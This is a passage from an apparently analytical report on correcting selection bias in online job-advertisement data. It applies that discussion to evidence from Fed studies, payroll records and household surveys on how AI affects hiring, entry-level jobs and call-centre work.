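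A researcher could make the assumption more plausible by using smaller cells, for example by separating hospital cleaners from office cleaners. But smaller cells are more often empty, and weighting cannot fill an empty cell. *Forecasting New Employment Using Nonrepresentative Online Job Advertisements* (Lovaglio and Mezzanzanica, 2026) divided 21.4 million Italian postings from 2013 to 2018 by region, sector, occupation and quarter. The share of cells with no postings was 40 per cent with nine broad occupational groups, 62 per cent with 43 groups and 78 per cent with 130.

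Multilevel regression and post-stratification, which pollsters use to estimate opinion in small areas, helps with cells with only a few postings. If a region has two postings for hospital cleaners, the model estimates their AI share partly from hospital cleaners in other regions and partly from other cleaners in the same region. The researcher then weights each cell's estimate by its share of the benchmark. The results are less erratic, but the method still assumes that unposted jobs are like posted jobs with the same known characteristics.

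### How selection models work

A sample selection model is meant for cases where that assumption fails. It estimates together whether a cell has any postings and, if so, how many. James Heckman developed the approach in the 1970s, and in simplified form it has two equations:

tendency to appear online = effects of region, sector, occupation and internet use + *u*

logarithm of the number of postings = effects of region, sector and occupation + *e*

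The second equation applies only to cells that have postings. The terms *u* and *e* stand for unobserved influences, and the model estimates the correlation between them. If the correlation is zero, the researcher can estimate the equations separately. If it is positive, cells with postings tend to have more of them than expected from their characteristics, so using those cells to fill in the empty ones would add too many postings.

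To separate the two equations reliably, the model needs at least one variable that affects whether jobs appear online but not how many jobs there are. Lovaglio and Mezzanzanica used measures such as the share of a region's residents who bank online. This is reasonable because employers are more likely to advertise online where people are used to the internet. But online banking may also spread fastest where the economy is growing, and a growing economy has more vacancies. The model adjusts for lasting differences between regions, but not for online banking and vacancies rising together.

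### The test on Italian postings

Lovaglio and Mezzanzanica's main study of selection bias, *Analyzing Non-Random Selectivity in Online Job Advertisements Using Eurostat Benchmark Data* (2026), compared the same Italian postings with two benchmarks from the labour force survey. The first, "recent job starters", covers people who began their job within the previous three months. The second, "new hires", is narrower and excludes the self-employed, unpaid family workers and staff in public administration. The survey counted 15.3 million recent job starters and 4.3 million new hires over the period, so the 21.4 million postings exceeded the first benchmark by 40 per cent and the second by almost 400 per cent.

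According to the abstract, selection models halved this bias, but the detailed results depend on the benchmark. The best model in the main study reduced the excess over new hires from 396 to 43 per cent, but it moved the total from 40 per cent above the number of recent starters to 60 per cent below it.

Lovaglio and Mezzanzanica also conclude that multilevel regression with post-stratification failed to reduce the bias. But they compare the multilevel model's predictions before any weighting. In the forecasting paper, these predictions exceeded new hires by 385 per cent, almost as much as the raw postings did. Weighting them to the benchmark totals would have made them match those totals exactly, whatever the quality of the model. The paper therefore compares two ways of predicting the number of postings and does not show that weighting fails.

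### Too many postings and too few farm jobs

A database can have far too many postings in total and still miss many jobs of a particular kind. About 0.5 per cent of the Italian postings, or 107,000, were in agriculture, where the survey counted 281,000 new hires. The total was too high because employers advertised other jobs much more often, and probably because some vacancies had several postings and others were never filled. Removing postings at random would reduce the total but increase the shortfall in agriculture.

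The selection model did something similar. Its most accurate version, in the forecasting paper, predicted a total of 4.03 million, only 6.5 per cent below the number of new hires. But the predicted number for agriculture was 38,000, further from the benchmark than the raw count. The published figures also allow a comparison of the occupational mix before and after the correction:

| Occupational group | Share of raw postings | Share after the model | Share of new hires |
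|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | 2.7% | 16.3% | 0.4% |
| Professionals | 18.1% | 21.1% | 8.9% |
| Technicians and associate professionals | 26.3% | 15.3% | 9.4% |
| Clerical support | 14.6% | 10.6% | 10.5% |
| Service and sales | 10.6% | 9.2% | 27.7% |
| Skilled farm, forestry and fishery workers | 0.1% | 6.0% | 1.1% |
| Craft and related trades | 12.6% | 8.8% | 13.6% |
| Plant and machine operators | 9.0% | 4.6% | 7.4% |
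| Elementary occupations | 6.2% | 8.1% | 21.0% |

The model corrected the share of clerical jobs almost perfectly and brought the share of technicians closer to their share of new hires, but it greatly overstated the share of managers. It raised the share of elementary occupations, which include cleaners and labourers, only from 6.2 to 8.1 per cent, although they made up 21 per cent of new hires. About 34 per cent of the raw postings would have to move to a different occupational group to match the mix of new hires, compared with about 39 per cent of the corrected postings, so by this measure the correction made the mix slightly worse.

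This matters for AI research because the share of postings that ask for AI skills depends on the mix of jobs, not their total number. Neither paper measured AI skills, but the invented rates from the first example show the likely effect. If 5 per cent of postings for managers, professionals and technicians ask for AI skills, and 0.2 per cent of all others do, the AI share would be about 2.5 per cent with the raw Italian mix and 2.7 per cent after the selection model. It would be 1.1 per cent if the postings had the same mix as new hires, which simple weighting by occupation ensures by construction.

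### Why the corrected total fell

The selection model uses the number of postings in each cell, the cell's characteristics and the measures of internet use. It includes nothing about new hires, so there is no obvious reason why its total should be close to the number of people hired. The total also varies with the details of the model. Different versions in the two papers produced totals of roughly 3.5, 4.0, 6.2 and 7.1 million from the same 21.4 million postings.

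Part of the fall may come from the use of logarithms. In the forecasting paper, Lovaglio and Mezzanzanica predicted the logarithm of the number of postings in each cell and then converted it back. Without an adjustment, which the paper does not mention, this gives a typical number of postings, which is usually lower than the average. If two similar cells have 10 and 1,000 postings, their average is 505, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 100.

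The shortfall is greater for a model that fits the data loosely, and the selection model's errors were almost three times as large as the multilevel model's. If the errors were normally distributed, the shortfall would be about half for the selection model and less than a tenth for the multilevel model. Some of the selection model's apparent advantage could therefore have little to do with missing vacancies.

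The evidence that Italian jobs were missing selectively is also weaker than it looks. Lovaglio and Mezzanzanica took a correlation of 0.98 or 0.99 between the two equations as strong evidence against the "missing at random" assumption, but the correlation could simply reflect how many vacancies the cells have. A cell with many vacancies is more likely to have at least one posting, even if employers choose at random which jobs to advertise. If every vacancy has a 10 per cent chance of appearing online, a cell with two vacancies has a 19 per cent chance of containing a posting, and a cell with 50 has a chance of more than 99 per cent.

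For 2022, the two researchers applied similar models to the European Union's collection of advertisements. In the main study, the correlation was no longer distinguishable from zero in any of the four countries they modelled once they had taken account of the other variables. The forecasting paper gives these totals:

| Country, 2022 | Postings (millions) | After the model (millions) | New hires (millions) |
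|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 7.7 | 6.8 | 6.3 |
| France | 9.7 | 5.8 | 4.2 |
| Italy | 3.4 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Spain | 1.0 | 0.7 | 3.2 |

The model lowered the total number of postings in all four countries. This brought it closer to the number of new hires in Germany, France and Italy, where postings had outnumbered hires, but further from it in Spain, where there had been fewer postings than hires. A model that corrected for missing jobs should have raised the Spanish total. Lovaglio and Mezzanzanica suggest that the way Spanish job portals select advertisements, or peculiarities of the labour market, may explain the result.

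### Whether new hires are a fair benchmark

Lovaglio and Mezzanzanica describe new hires as a lower bound for vacancies, because employers do not fill every vacancy. If so, a perfectly corrected count of online advertisements would still be somewhat higher than the number of new hires. They therefore advise readers to use the percentages to compare methods, not as exact measures of error.

There can be fewer postings than new hires, because employers also hire without advertising and one posting can lead to several hires. In Spain there were three new hires for every posting. The survey also misses some very short jobs.

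The Italian new-hire figures raise a further doubt. New hires made up only 28 per cent of recent job starters from 2013 to 2018 but 74 per cent in the first three quarters of 2022, although the researchers describe the exclusions in much the same way. Self-employment and public-sector hiring can hardly have shrunk enough to explain the difference. If the share had also been 74 per cent in the earlier period, there would have been 11.3 million new hires. The raw postings would then have exceeded new hires by about 90 per cent instead of almost 400 per cent, and the corrected totals would have been much too low.

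New hires are more useful as a benchmark for the mix of jobs than for the total number. To estimate what share of newly started jobs involves AI, a researcher needs to know how many new hires become cleaners, sales assistants or engineers. Detailed survey records include this information, but they come out almost two years late. Eurostat's figures for recent job starters appear within two quarters, but they are broken down by sector, not occupation. Lovaglio and Mezzanzanica want Eurostat to publish them by broad occupational group, because advertisements identify a job's occupation more reliably than its sector.

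The delay is probably less serious for research on AI skills than it sounds, because the occupational mix of hiring usually changes slowly. A researcher could weight today's postings to a two-year-old benchmark and still measure a rapid rise in AI demand within each occupation. This would work badly only after a sudden change in hiring, such as when restaurants closed in the pandemic.

### Which errors each method can repair

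| Method | Error it can repair | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting, or post-stratification | The wrong mix of occupations, sectors or regions | A reliable benchmark and enough postings in every cell |
| Calibration | The wrong mix on several characteristics at once | Benchmark totals for each characteristic |
| Multilevel regression and post-stratification | Erratic results from cells with few postings | Similar cells with more postings, and a benchmark |
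| Sample selection model | In principle, cells that are empty for reasons the researcher cannot observe | A variable that affects whether jobs appear online but not how many there are |
| Weighting by number of vacancies | One advertisement for several jobs | The number of jobs behind each advertisement |
| Weighting by one divided by days online | Too few short-lived postings in a snapshot | Accurate start and end dates |

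The methods can be combined. For example, a researcher could count the vacancies behind each advertisement and then weight the result by occupation. But none of them can recover AI use that the advertisements do not mention. If accountants use a chatbot every day but no advertisement for an accountant mentions AI, their AI posting share will be zero under any weighting.

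## How the gaps affect conclusions about where AI changes work

In 2026, economists in three parts of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, used Lightcast's database of job postings to study whether AI was reducing demand for workers. The Dallas Fed concluded that it was, at least in some occupations. The New York Fed found little sign of a reduction, and the Board of Governors found no fall in postings at firms or in industries that had adopted AI. Since all three used the same database, most of the disagreement must come from how they used it. But their results also depend on how the database's coverage changed over time, which is hard to observe.

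### Three studies of one database

In *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact*, Dodini and Smith studied job postings in Texas. They measured each occupation's exposure to AI by the share of its tasks that AI can automate, which Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, estimated from how people use Claude. They compared postings for more and less exposed occupations within the same industry, so a slump across the whole technology industry would not count as an effect of AI. Postings for occupations with 10 percentage points more automatable tasks fell by 5 per cent by the end of 2023 and by about 8 per cent by early 2025, relative to less exposed occupations. The same statistical model gave similar results for the whole United States.

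Ten points is a large difference on this scale, since only about 5 per cent of a medical records technician's tasks count as automatable, and the published figures imply an average of roughly 4 per cent across firms' postings. The estimated effect on all Lightcast postings in Texas is therefore much smaller, at 1.8 per cent in 2024 and 2.6 per cent in 2025. These totals also require an extra assumption, because the model measures only a difference between occupations. If firms used their savings on programmers to hire more drivers, total postings would have fallen by less.

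The New York study, Liberty Street Economics' *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026), covers the whole country from 2018 to 2025. Its exposure score also comes from Anthropic. A task scores higher if AI could do most of it, if people use AI for it, and if they mostly hand it over to the AI instead of working on it with the AI. The study compares occupations that score at least 0.2 out of 1 with all the others.

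Postings for the highly exposed occupations fell relative to the rest. But the fall began before 2022, did not clearly speed up after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and levelled off after 2023. The study also compared junior and senior roles within the highly exposed occupations. If AI were mainly replacing beginners, postings for junior roles should have fallen further than those for senior roles, but the gap between the two showed no clear trend.

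Liu and Webber at the Board examined whether firms and industries that adopt AI later post fewer jobs overall. They compared new postings from September 2023 through November 2025 with AI adoption one, three, six and twelve months earlier. They measured adoption in 72 industries using the Census Bureau's business survey, and in individual firms using the share of earlier postings that asked for AI or machine-learning expertise.

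Among firms, the relationship between AI share and job postings was slightly positive after one to six months and zero after twelve. The largest estimate for all firms, 0.082, means that a firm whose AI share rose from 0 to 100 per cent would post about 8 per cent more jobs. The average AI share was 1.6 per cent, so the implied increase at that share is 0.13 per cent (0.082 × 1.6). Liu and Webber reasonably treat this as no effect.

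Their industry estimates are much less precise. If AI use in an industry rises by ten percentage points, the margin of error for the change in postings six months later runs from a fall of about 4 per cent to a rise of about 3 per cent. That range includes a fall as large as the one Dodini and Smith estimate for all Texas postings.

### Why the results differ

The Dallas and New York results are more similar than the conclusions drawn from them. Both show that postings for exposed occupations declined relative to others, and that much of the decline had happened by the end of 2023. Dodini and Smith attribute the change since ChatGPT's release to AI. If the decline in Texas also began before the release, some of their 8 per cent continues an older trend. The results differ more clearly for 2024, when the gap kept growing in the Dallas estimate but not in the New York one.

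The comparison group is a more likely reason for this difference than geography, which does not explain it because the Dallas model gave similar results for the whole country. The New York study adjusts for lasting differences between occupations and for economy-wide changes, but it does not compare occupations within the same industry, so a boom or slump in technology hiring would affect its results more than the Dallas ones. The New York study's cut-off also groups an occupation that scores 0.21 with one that scores 0.6, which could make an effect on the most exposed jobs harder to detect, although other cut-offs gave similar results.

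The Board's finding is partly compatible with a decline in exposed occupations. If a firm posts 20 jobs for programmers and 80 for other staff one year, then 14 and 86 the next, its postings for programmers fall by 30 per cent but its total stays at 100. Liu and Webber say any large losses in particular occupations must have been offset in this way.

But Dodini and Smith also found that firms' total postings fell. They followed Texas firms that were in the data throughout, and measured each firm's exposure to AI by the occupations it had advertised for before ChatGPT was released. The more exposed firms had cut their postings by 5 to 6 per cent by mid-2024 and by 8 to 9 per cent by early 2026.

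The remaining conflict probably comes from the difference between exposure to AI and adoption of it. A firm with many exposed jobs may not have adopted AI, while one that advertises for AI experts may be expanding. In data from the 2010s, Acemoglu and colleagues found that exposure was associated with less hiring for non-AI jobs, while AI postings were associated with more. Liu and Webber also think their small positive estimates reflect the kind of firm that invests in AI rather than an effect of AI.

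By the Dallas estimate, 5 percentage points of the 8 per cent decline had occurred by the end of 2023, so a study that begins in September 2023 would miss most of the decline.

The Dallas study also found that the more exposed firms shifted their advertising towards jobs that are harder to automate, which Dodini and Smith interpret as a sign that AI is replacing labour. Some of this shift could be chance. A firm that happened to need several programmers in 2022 would count as highly exposed and would probably advertise for fewer programmers later even without AI.

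### How a change in coverage can look like an effect of AI

All three studies count postings, although what they want to know about is vacancies. If every advertised vacancy has exactly one posting, the two are related as follows:

observed postings = vacancies × coverage rate

Suppose a database contains 90 per cent of vacancies for accountants but only 50 per cent of those for cleaners. It will make accountants look too important, but it can still measure changes correctly. If vacancies for cleaners fall by a tenth, so do the postings. Economists rely on this when they use occupation fixed effects, which compare each occupation with its own average over time. In logarithms, the relationship becomes:

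change in log postings = change in log vacancies + change in log coverage

If an occupation's coverage rate is constant, the last term is zero and the gap does not bias the estimate. Otherwise, the change in coverage appears in the model's results as a change in demand.

In the following example, employers have the same vacancies in both years but advertise more of the less exposed jobs online.

| | Exposed jobs | Less exposed jobs | Ratio of postings |
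|---|---|---|---|
| Vacancies in both years | 1,000 | 1,000 | |
| Coverage, first year | 90% | 50% | |
| Postings, first year | 900 | 500 | 1.80 |
| Coverage, second year | 90% | 55% | |
| Postings, second year | 900 | 550 | 1.64 |

In this example, postings for exposed jobs appear to fall by about 9 per cent relative to the others, although demand has not changed. That is slightly more than the Dallas estimate for a ten-point difference in automatable tasks. The example illustrates how large the error could be and is not evidence that it occurred.

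Adjusting for economy-wide changes would help only if coverage rose by the same percentage in both groups. That can't continue for long when one group is close to full coverage, because a rate of 90 per cent can rise by at most a ninth. As more recruitment moves online, coverage can therefore rise by a larger percentage for the jobs that are poorly covered. Many of them are manual jobs with low AI exposure. Dodini and Smith name farming, construction, building maintenance and personal services as under-represented in Lightcast. The gaps are therefore a problem even for a study of office work, because manual jobs form much of the comparison group.

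The error can also go in the opposite direction. If restaurants and builders moved their ads from job boards to private social media groups, and coverage of less exposed jobs fell from 50 to 45 per cent, postings for exposed jobs would appear to rise by 11 per cent relative to postings for less exposed ones.

Coverage probably changed less after 2022 than before the pandemic, because Canadian and US data suggest that most of the shift to online recruitment was over by 2020. This makes a large error in the Dallas estimate less likely, though coverage of particular occupations could still have changed even if total coverage was stable. The risk is greater at the start of the New York series, in 2018 and 2019, when many employers were still moving their recruitment online. Liu and Webber recognise that the mix of jobs advertised online changes over long periods, but consider their own period,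 which begins in 2023, too short for this to matter.

The Dallas design compares occupations within an industry, which removes any change in coverage that the whole industry shares. It does not remove changes that differ between occupations, such as when hospitals that have always advertised online for billing clerks begin to do so for cleaners. The results for existing firms are more reassuring because they exclude employers that were new to online advertising and still show a decline of about the same size.

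The number of postings per vacancy can change too. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, point out that generative AI may lead employers to create more postings that they do not seriously intend to fill. If this is most common in office work, it could hide a fall in demand. For example, if vacancies for exposed jobs fell by 9 per cent but employers published 10 per cent more postings for each one, the number of postings would hardly change (0.91 × 1.10 ≈ 1.00). The total error in the Fed studies could therefore go in either direction.

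### The likely direction of error

The direction of the error is clearer for some conclusions because they depend on which jobs are missing rather than on how coverage has changed.

| Conclusion drawn from postings | Likely error | How sure |
|---|---|---|
| Share of jobs that require AI skills | Too high, because many low-skilled jobs are missing | Fairly sure for new hires, less so for open vacancies |
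| Share of firms that use AI | Too low, because most firms can use AI without advertising for AI skills | Very sure |
| Spread across occupations | Too little AI use in manual and low-skilled jobs compared with professional ones | Probable, but the size is unknown |
| Differences between regions | Gap in AI posting shares between cities and rural areas too small | Plausible, but depends on local coverage |
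| Differences between firm sizes | Too little AI use in small firms compared with large ones | Fairly sure |
| Change in demand for exposed occupations | Either direction | Unknown |
| Fall in entry-level hiring | Probably too small | Unsure |
| Effects on low-wage work | Mostly missed | Sure that evidence is thin, but not whether the missing effects are good or bad |

The share of job postings that ask for AI skills can therefore overstate demand for those skills while understating AI use. A researcher who finds that this share is 4 per cent needs to say whether "spread" means demand for AI skills or use of AI before treating the figure as a cautious estimate of AI's spread or as an upper limit on it.

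Job-posting data can also overstate demand for AI skills in some occupations. For example, mentions of AI recruitment tools make that demand look higher than it is in restaurant and nursing jobs.

In regional comparisons, the shortage of rural postings exaggerates the cities' lead if a researcher counts all postings, but it can understate their lead in the share of postings that ask for AI skills. Suppose a city and a rural region each have 10,000 vacancies, and that 5 per cent of high-skilled jobs and no low-skilled ones require AI skills. Employers advertise 90 per cent of high-skilled jobs online in both places, but 60 per cent of low-skilled jobs in the city and only 30 per cent in the rural region.

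| | City | Rural region |
|---|---|---|
| High-skilled vacancies | 5,000 | 2,000 |
| Low-skilled vacancies | 5,000 | 8,000 |
| AI share of all vacancies | 2.5% | 1.0% |
| Postings | 7,500 | 4,200 |
| AI postings | 225 | 90 |
| AI posting share | 3.0% | 2.1% |

AI jobs' share of all vacancies is two and a half times as high in the city as in the rural region, but their share of job postings is only 1.4 times as high. Postings overstate the rural share because the total leaves out so many of the region's low-skilled jobs.

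Results based mainly on large employers may not hold for the small firms that postings tend to miss. Liu and Webber found a stronger relationship at large firms, defined as those with at least 300 postings over the period. After one month, the estimate was 0.210 for these firms and 0.082 for all firms, though both were close to zero by twelve months.

### Entry-level hiring

Studies of job postings have produced conflicting results on entry-level jobs. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, describe a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found that in industries with widespread AI use, the entry-level share of postings in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 per cent below its average since 2021. In the broader economy, the share had barely changed. But according to AlbanyCEO's *New Data Challenges AI Job Loss Narrative* (2026), a University of Maryland project found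 that entry-level jobs rose to 12.6 per cent of US postings in 2025, the highest share in eight years apart from the hiring surge after the pandemic.

Both findings could be true, because shops and care homes may be advertising more jobs for beginners while banks advertise fewer. The fall in industries that use AI is modest. If the entry-level share there had averaged 12 per cent, an 8 per cent fall would take it to about 11 per cent. Part of the fall may also be a return to normal, since an average that begins in 2021 includes the post-pandemic surge.

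Postings could miss a fall in entry-level hiring because one advertisement can cover many jobs. If a bank recruits 50 graduates a year through one advertisement and cuts the intake to 30, the number of postings stays the same. Senior jobs are more likely to be advertised individually, so a 40 per cent cut in senior hiring would show up in full.

"Entry-level" also describes the job, not the person hired. When jobs are scarce, an employer may give a junior post to a 30-year-old with experience, so young people could find it harder to get work even if the number of junior postings didn't fall. Dodini and Smith note that fewer than half of firms' typical advertisements explicitly require more than two years' experience, and conclude that a fall in postings is likely to hurt newcomers most. But an employer that doesn't state a requirement may still prefer experienced applicants.

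### What payroll records add

Payroll records include workers regardless of how they found their jobs, so they can show whether employment also fell when postings declined. The best-known study using such records is by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who first published it in August 2025 and updated it a year later. They use data from ADP, the largest US payroll company, on a fixed set of firms that together employ 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month.

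They sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure. Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three groups (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). In data up to July 2025, the shortfall was 15 per cent. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

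These results are consistent with the Dallas study's conclusion that exposed occupations have weakened through reduced hiring. The rate at which young workers left exposed jobs fell at least as much as the rate at which they left other jobs, so layoffs do not explain the gap. The payroll data are also consistent with Liu and Webber's conclusion that there has been no general collapse. Total employment at the ADP firms grew by about 6 per cent, and even in the most exposed group it grew by about 4 per cent.

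Some evidence also supports the New York Fed's doubts about timing. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and the middle of 2020, then fell by about 30. Roughly 13 points of that fall only reversed the pandemic boom, and relative employment was back to its 2018–2019 level by November 2022. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that a simple return to normal would have stopped there, but the decline continued for more than three years.

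The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which updates the payroll figures every month, attributes the declines before 2024 mostly to causes other than AI. If the same is true of hiring in Texas, AI explains only part of the decline in the Dallas estimate, because most of it had happened by the end of 2023. However, employers change their job advertising before their payrolls change, so an effect of AI could appear in postings first.

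The payroll data seem to conflict with the New York study on two points. The employment gap has kept widening, while the gap in postings levelled off. The employment gap is also confined to young workers, while postings for junior and senior roles moved together. These differences may arise partly because postings measure a flow and employment is a stock.

Suppose that every year 40 per cent of the young workers in an exposed occupation leave it or become too old for the age group, while only 10 per cent of the experienced workers leave. Hiring exactly replaces these workers until employers cut it by 20 per cent at all ages and keep it at that lower level.

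| | Fall in hiring | Employment after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young workers | 20% | −8% | −13% | −16% |
| Experienced workers | 20% | −2% | −4% | −5% |

The gap in hiring is constant and the same for both groups, but young people's employment keeps falling, and by much more than the other group's. So an equal decline in junior and senior postings could harm young workers most.

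A general slowdown cannot be the whole explanation, even if it hurts young workers most because they depend on new hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues considered this possibility and found that firms had cut hiring of young workers in AI-exposed jobs below the level needed to replace those who left, but had not done so for other groups. They found a similar gap in occupations that do not require a degree, where people start work earlier.

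Education raises a more serious doubt about the size of the AI effect, because the most exposed occupations employ many graduates. In the data that go back to 2018, young workers' employment in these occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed, but by only 9 points after an adjustment for the share of graduates. The smaller figure is better if graduates have struggled for other reasons, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic. But if AI is replacing the kind of knowledge people acquire at university, the adjustment removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure.

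Payroll data also have selection problems. The ADP sample over-represents large firms, manufacturing and occupations with high AI exposure, and under-represents shops, hotels and restaurants. It includes few firms with fewer than ten employees. The main results exclude part-time and temporary workers, although including them changes the results little. Lightcast has several similar gaps, so agreement between the two sources is weaker evidence than it would be if one covered what the other misses.

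Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers grew by 13 percentage points in the ADP sample but by only about 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large official household survey. The 2-point change is too small to distinguish from zero. The results were similar in professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points, but differed in education, health and public administration, where the survey showed exposed young workers doing better than others. Changes in the survey's weights may account for some of the difference. The payroll results therefore seem reliable for office work in business services, but it would be unwise to apply the 19 per cent to the whole economy.

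The payroll results also vary by region. Employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations fell by about 21 per cent in the West, 13 per cent in the Northeast, 9 per cent in the Midwest and 7 per cent in the South, which includes Texas. The Dallas study found similar effects in Texas and nationally, but it covered workers of all ages and compared occupations with one another.

### Government records

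*You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a Census Bureau working paper, uses official records that match workers to employers, so its data do not depend on one company's customers. The records do not identify occupations, so the paper compares industries within each state by their AI exposure. In the most exposed fifth, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12 per cent, after statistical adjustments, over the ten quarters following ChatGPT's release, while it stayed stable in less exposed industries. The main cause was a sudden and lasting drop in hiring.

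The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but only because the number of workers had fallen. If an industry used to employ 100 young people and hire 20 a year, and now employs 88 and hires 17.6, its hiring rate is 20 per cent in both cases. A researcher who looked only at the rate would conclude that the problem was over, although the industry still hires 12 per cent fewer young people than before.

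A sudden drop followed by a steady lower level resembles the levelling off that Liberty Street Economics found in postings. The New York study takes this as evidence against AI gradually replacing workers, but it would fit a single cut in hiring that employers never reversed. Such a rapid response is a little surprising, because few firms could have reorganised their work around ChatGPT within months. Tucker also found signs of earlier changes around the start of the pandemic, and estimated that monetary policy might explain up to a quarter of the relative fall in young people's employment.

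### What household surveys show

Household surveys have the broadest coverage because they include people in every kind of job and people without one, but their samples are small. The Current Population Survey, the monthly survey behind the official US unemployment rate, includes few young workers in any one group of occupations.

Atkinson and Yamco, in *Young workers’ employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*, averaged the data over twelve months to reduce this problem. They found that the employment share of 20- to 24-year-olds in the most exposed third of occupations fell from 16.4 per cent in November 2022 to 15.5 per cent in September 2025. Layoffs had not increased. The main change was that fewer young people moved straight into these jobs from outside the labour force, for example after finishing their studies. Even if everyone affected had become unemployed, the national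 unemployment rate would have risen by only 0.1 percentage points.

The surveys are less consistent about unemployed people. Atkinson and Yamco found that the chance of finding work had changed about as much for young people from exposed occupations as for other groups. But *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026) found that unemployment had risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among the young, because people were taking longer to find new jobs. Both studies rule out a wave of job losses as the main cause.

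Unemployment by occupation is hard to measure because the survey records each person's last job. A computer science graduate who used to wait tables and cannot find work as a programmer counts as an unemployed waiter. This makes AI's effect on graduates look smaller and adds to measured unemployment in the comparison group.

One way around this is to study all recent graduates, whatever their occupation. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no unusual rise in their unemployment in the summer of 2026, compared with either earlier summers or older graduates and young people without degrees. The rate was nearly two percentage points higher when it included those who wanted a job but were not officially unemployed, but it still showed no significant increase.

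This suggests that most graduates who miss out on exposed jobs find other work, or that too few have missed out so far to change the overall rate. Hiring for exposed jobs could still have fallen, because a graduate who wanted to be an analyst and now works in a shop counts as employed.

White-collar employment as a whole has also weakened. According to the report that Irwin and Brown describe, it is 1.5 million jobs below its 2005–2019 growth trend. It has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers think the missing workers were never hired, which fits the payroll evidence. But they also mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible causes, and a comparison with the earlier trend cannot separate their effects from those of AI.

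### Low-wage work and call centres

Payroll data show no sign of a general decline in low-wage work, but they offer little reassurance about it. On the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's dashboard, employment of stock clerks has changed in much the same way at all ages, and employment of home health aides has grown most among the youngest workers. Both occupations have low exposure scores. But payroll records, like postings, cannot show whether AI has changed the pace or supervision of this work, because a worker who stays employed under closer supervision does not change the headcount.

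Call centres are a useful test because AI can do much of the work, yet many of the workers are not highly paid specialists. A call centre that installs a chatbot and recruits fewer agents could post no jobs asking for AI skills in the year when AI changes its business most.

Employment figures do show a decline in call-centre work. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* puts worldwide call-centre employment 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. Of 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the last eight were lower than a year earlier. The decline began in high-income countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment followed other office and administrative employment until ChatGPT appeared. Since then, it has stalled or shrunk while the other employment has kept growing.

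The dashboard shows that the number of US customer service representatives aged 30 or under has fallen markedly, while the number of older ones has grown. US data alone cannot show whether the fall was caused by AI or by call centres moving abroad. Because the decline is worldwide, relocation is unlikely to explain all of it, but Revelio Labs relies on online professional profiles, which some call-centre workers do not have.

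The Philippines seems to be an exception. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports that the country's outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and was still growing. That total includes IT and other business services, so it could rise even if call centres stopped hiring. The Philippines may also be gaining work that richer countries are losing.

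A count of all advertisements for call-centre agents, whether or not they mention AI, would match the employment figures more closely than the share of advertisements that mention AI. Turnover and advertisements that cover several vacancies would still distort the count.
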